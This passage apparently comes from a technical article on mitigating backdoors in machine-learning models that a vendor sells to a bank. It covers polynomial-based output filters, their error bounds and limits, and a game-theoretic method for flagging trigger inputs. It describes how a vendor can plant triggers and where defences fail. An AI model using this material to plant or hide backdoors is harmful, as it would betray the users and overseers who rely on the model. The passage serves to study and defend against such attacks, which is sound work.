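For example, let a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, with true values of 0.77 at y and 0.74 at y′. These values give an estimate of 0.5, which is correct if the function is linear. But if the model returns 0.76 and 0.75, the estimate is 0.67. An error of 0.01 in each lookup produces an error of 0.17 in the estimate, because the lookups are close together compared with their distance from x. This is typical when there are many features, since most of the region's volume then lies near its edge.

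The filter limits the problem by discarding pairs for which a/|a − b| exceeds 4n. Guaranteeing an error of at most δ at every query still requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on all but 1% of inputs. The filter needs no labelled data, uses up to 320s pairs, and fails with probability at most 4e^(−s). For s = 10, that is at most 3,200 pairs (6,400 lookups) and a failure probability of at most 0.02%, regardless of the number of features.

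The vendor can still decide where the answer falls within the permitted error. If δ = 0.1, a favoured applicant could gain almost 0.1. A second version of the filter uses labelled data to measure and subtract this bias, so the answer is right on average. It assumes that the noise in the labels is symmetric and outside the attacker's control. The paper also states that, when the number of features n is large enough, this version turns model errors of δ/n into answers with an error of at most δ/n^(1/10). The formula in its proof requires n to be more than about 10^51.

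As with the earlier filters, a fixed seed keeps each applicant's score the same across queries. However, the bank must draw the seed after the vendor delivers the model, since the vendor could otherwise corrupt the inputs that the filter will look up. Setting s = 55 is enough for a guarantee that covers all 10^20 possible applications under one seed. Each query then takes at most 35,200 lookups, and the guarantee fails for less than 0.1% of seeds.

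### Polynomials of higher degree

The same method works if the true function is close to a polynomial of degree d, where no term multiplies more than d features together, counting repeats. Along any line, the polynomial depends on a single variable, and d + 1 points determine it. The filter draws d + 1 inputs on each line, fits a polynomial to the model's outputs and evaluates it at x. This takes s(d + 1) lookups and again needs no labelled data.

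According to the proof, the error now grows by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d. The following table shows what is needed to get an answer within 0.1 of the truth. For degree 1 it uses the special linear filter with s = 10, and for the higher degrees it uses s = 2,000. The failure probability is at most 0.02% in every row.

| Features | Degree | Coefficients in the polynomial | Lookups per query, at most | Model error allowed on most inputs |
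|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 6,400 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 6,400 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 2 | 66 | 6,000 | 2.4 × 10^(−9) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 501,501 | 6,000 | 2.4 × 10^(−13) |
| 10 | 3 | 286 | 8,000 | 6.7 × 10^(−14) |

With ten features, the bank could fit a quadratic polynomial itself from a few hundred accurate examples. The filter saves the most data with 1,000 features, where the polynomial has half a million coefficients, but there it requires an impossibly accurate model. Even with ten features, the filter at degree 2 requires the model's errors to be smaller than the rounding errors in the 32-bit numbers that many neural networks use.

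Better analysis could improve the constants, but a filter that must recover the true value cannot avoid this kind of growth. For example, on a ball of radius 1 with 100 features, the function (1 − ‖x‖²)², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre, is a polynomial of degree 4 that equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball. A model that returns 0 everywhere is therefore accurate almost everywhere, whether the true function is this polynomial or 0 everywhere, and its outputs cannot be used to determine whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

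### Why polynomials are easier to correct than monotone functions

The method needs few lookups because a polynomial's values in one place determine its values everywhere else. Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds are much weaker assumptions. For an applicant in the middle of the range on ten features with 100 levels each, only about one random input in 500 is comparable, and looking it up gives at most an upper or a lower bound on the applicant's score. A Lipschitz limit of 0.01 per level is no more useful, since a random input is about 250 levels away in total and the limit therefore allows its score to differ by up to 2.5, when scores only range from 0 to 1.

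A filter that relies only on these properties must therefore evaluate the model near the query, where the vendor can corrupt every output. The exponential lower bounds from the earlier section also apply if the filter must leave good models nearly unchanged.

On the other hand, a monotone or Lipschitz filter keeps its guarantee whatever the true function is. If the true default risk jumps at some income, the linear filter extends a straight line across the jump, and its answers can be badly wrong even when the vendor is honest. When the polynomial assumption holds, the filter's answers stay within δ of a polynomial h. If h is monotone, two answers can be out of order by at most 2δ, and the bank could remove these violations by running a monotone filter on the result.

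The assumptions rarely fit credit data. Applicants are not spread evenly over a convex region, so a model that is accurate for real applicants may be wrong on many of the random inputs that the filter queries. The theorems also require the model's outputs to be close to the recorded outcomes for almost all the data. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on chance, so no model could meet this condition. A model that approximates a slow but exact engineering calculation would fit the assumptions better.

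Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that the bank can test the model's accuracy with about 1/ε² labelled examples, where ε is the permitted share of bad outputs. For ε = 1%, that is about 10,000 examples, more than enough to fit a linear model with ten features from scratch. The method's security depends on the assumption about the true function, which the bank generally cannot test in the same way.

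A mitigator has to assume something about the data. A 2009 theorem by Feldman shows that if inputs can follow any distribution, learning with lookups needs about as much data as learning from random labelled examples. This is because a learner with only random examples could draw a large sample, treat it as the whole population and answer every lookup from it. A mitigator that worked for all distributions would therefore need about as much data as training a new model.

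### Flagging suspicious inputs

A defender can try to recognize a trigger when someone submits it, instead of repairing the output. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a yes/no function f and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker replaces f with a function that differs from it at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

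The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it before choosing f, the original function could have the unusual output and the altered function the normal one, so the defender could not tell which function was the original.

The defender predicts the output at the submitted input from the function's outputs at random inputs, and flags the input if the prediction doesn't match the actual output. A small sample gives poor predictions, but a large one is likely to include altered outputs. The defender therefore makes many predictions from separate samples of moderate size and takes a vote.

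With unlimited computing time, the strategy's lowest possible failure probability is proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions, up to the 50% of random guessing. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a linear classifier with ten features has a VC dimension of 11. If ε = 1/10,000, a sample of 400 inputs has at most a 4% chance of containing an altered output, and the prediction method used in the proof is otherwise wrong less than 3% of the time.

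Monotone classifiers are much harder to defend. With 20 yes/no features, 184,756 inputs have exactly ten features present. No two of these inputs are comparable, so a monotone classifier can label them in any way, and the VC dimension of the class is at least 184,756. Changing the output at one of these inputs can leave the classifier monotone, and the outputs at the others do not reveal the change.

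Christiano and colleagues show that when computing time is limited, every class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender can check an input in about the time the tree takes to classify it, although no comparably fast way of learning such trees is known.

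Flagging does not require the true function to be a polynomial. The defender in the game receives the model's full description, but the voting strategy uses only the model's outputs, so in principle black-box access is enough. The bank would still have to know that the honest and altered models both belong to a class with a small VC dimension. The game also assumes a random trigger, while a vendor who sells profile cleaning chooses the altered applications. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume instead that nature chooses the data and the attacker chooses the input, which is closer to the bank's situation.
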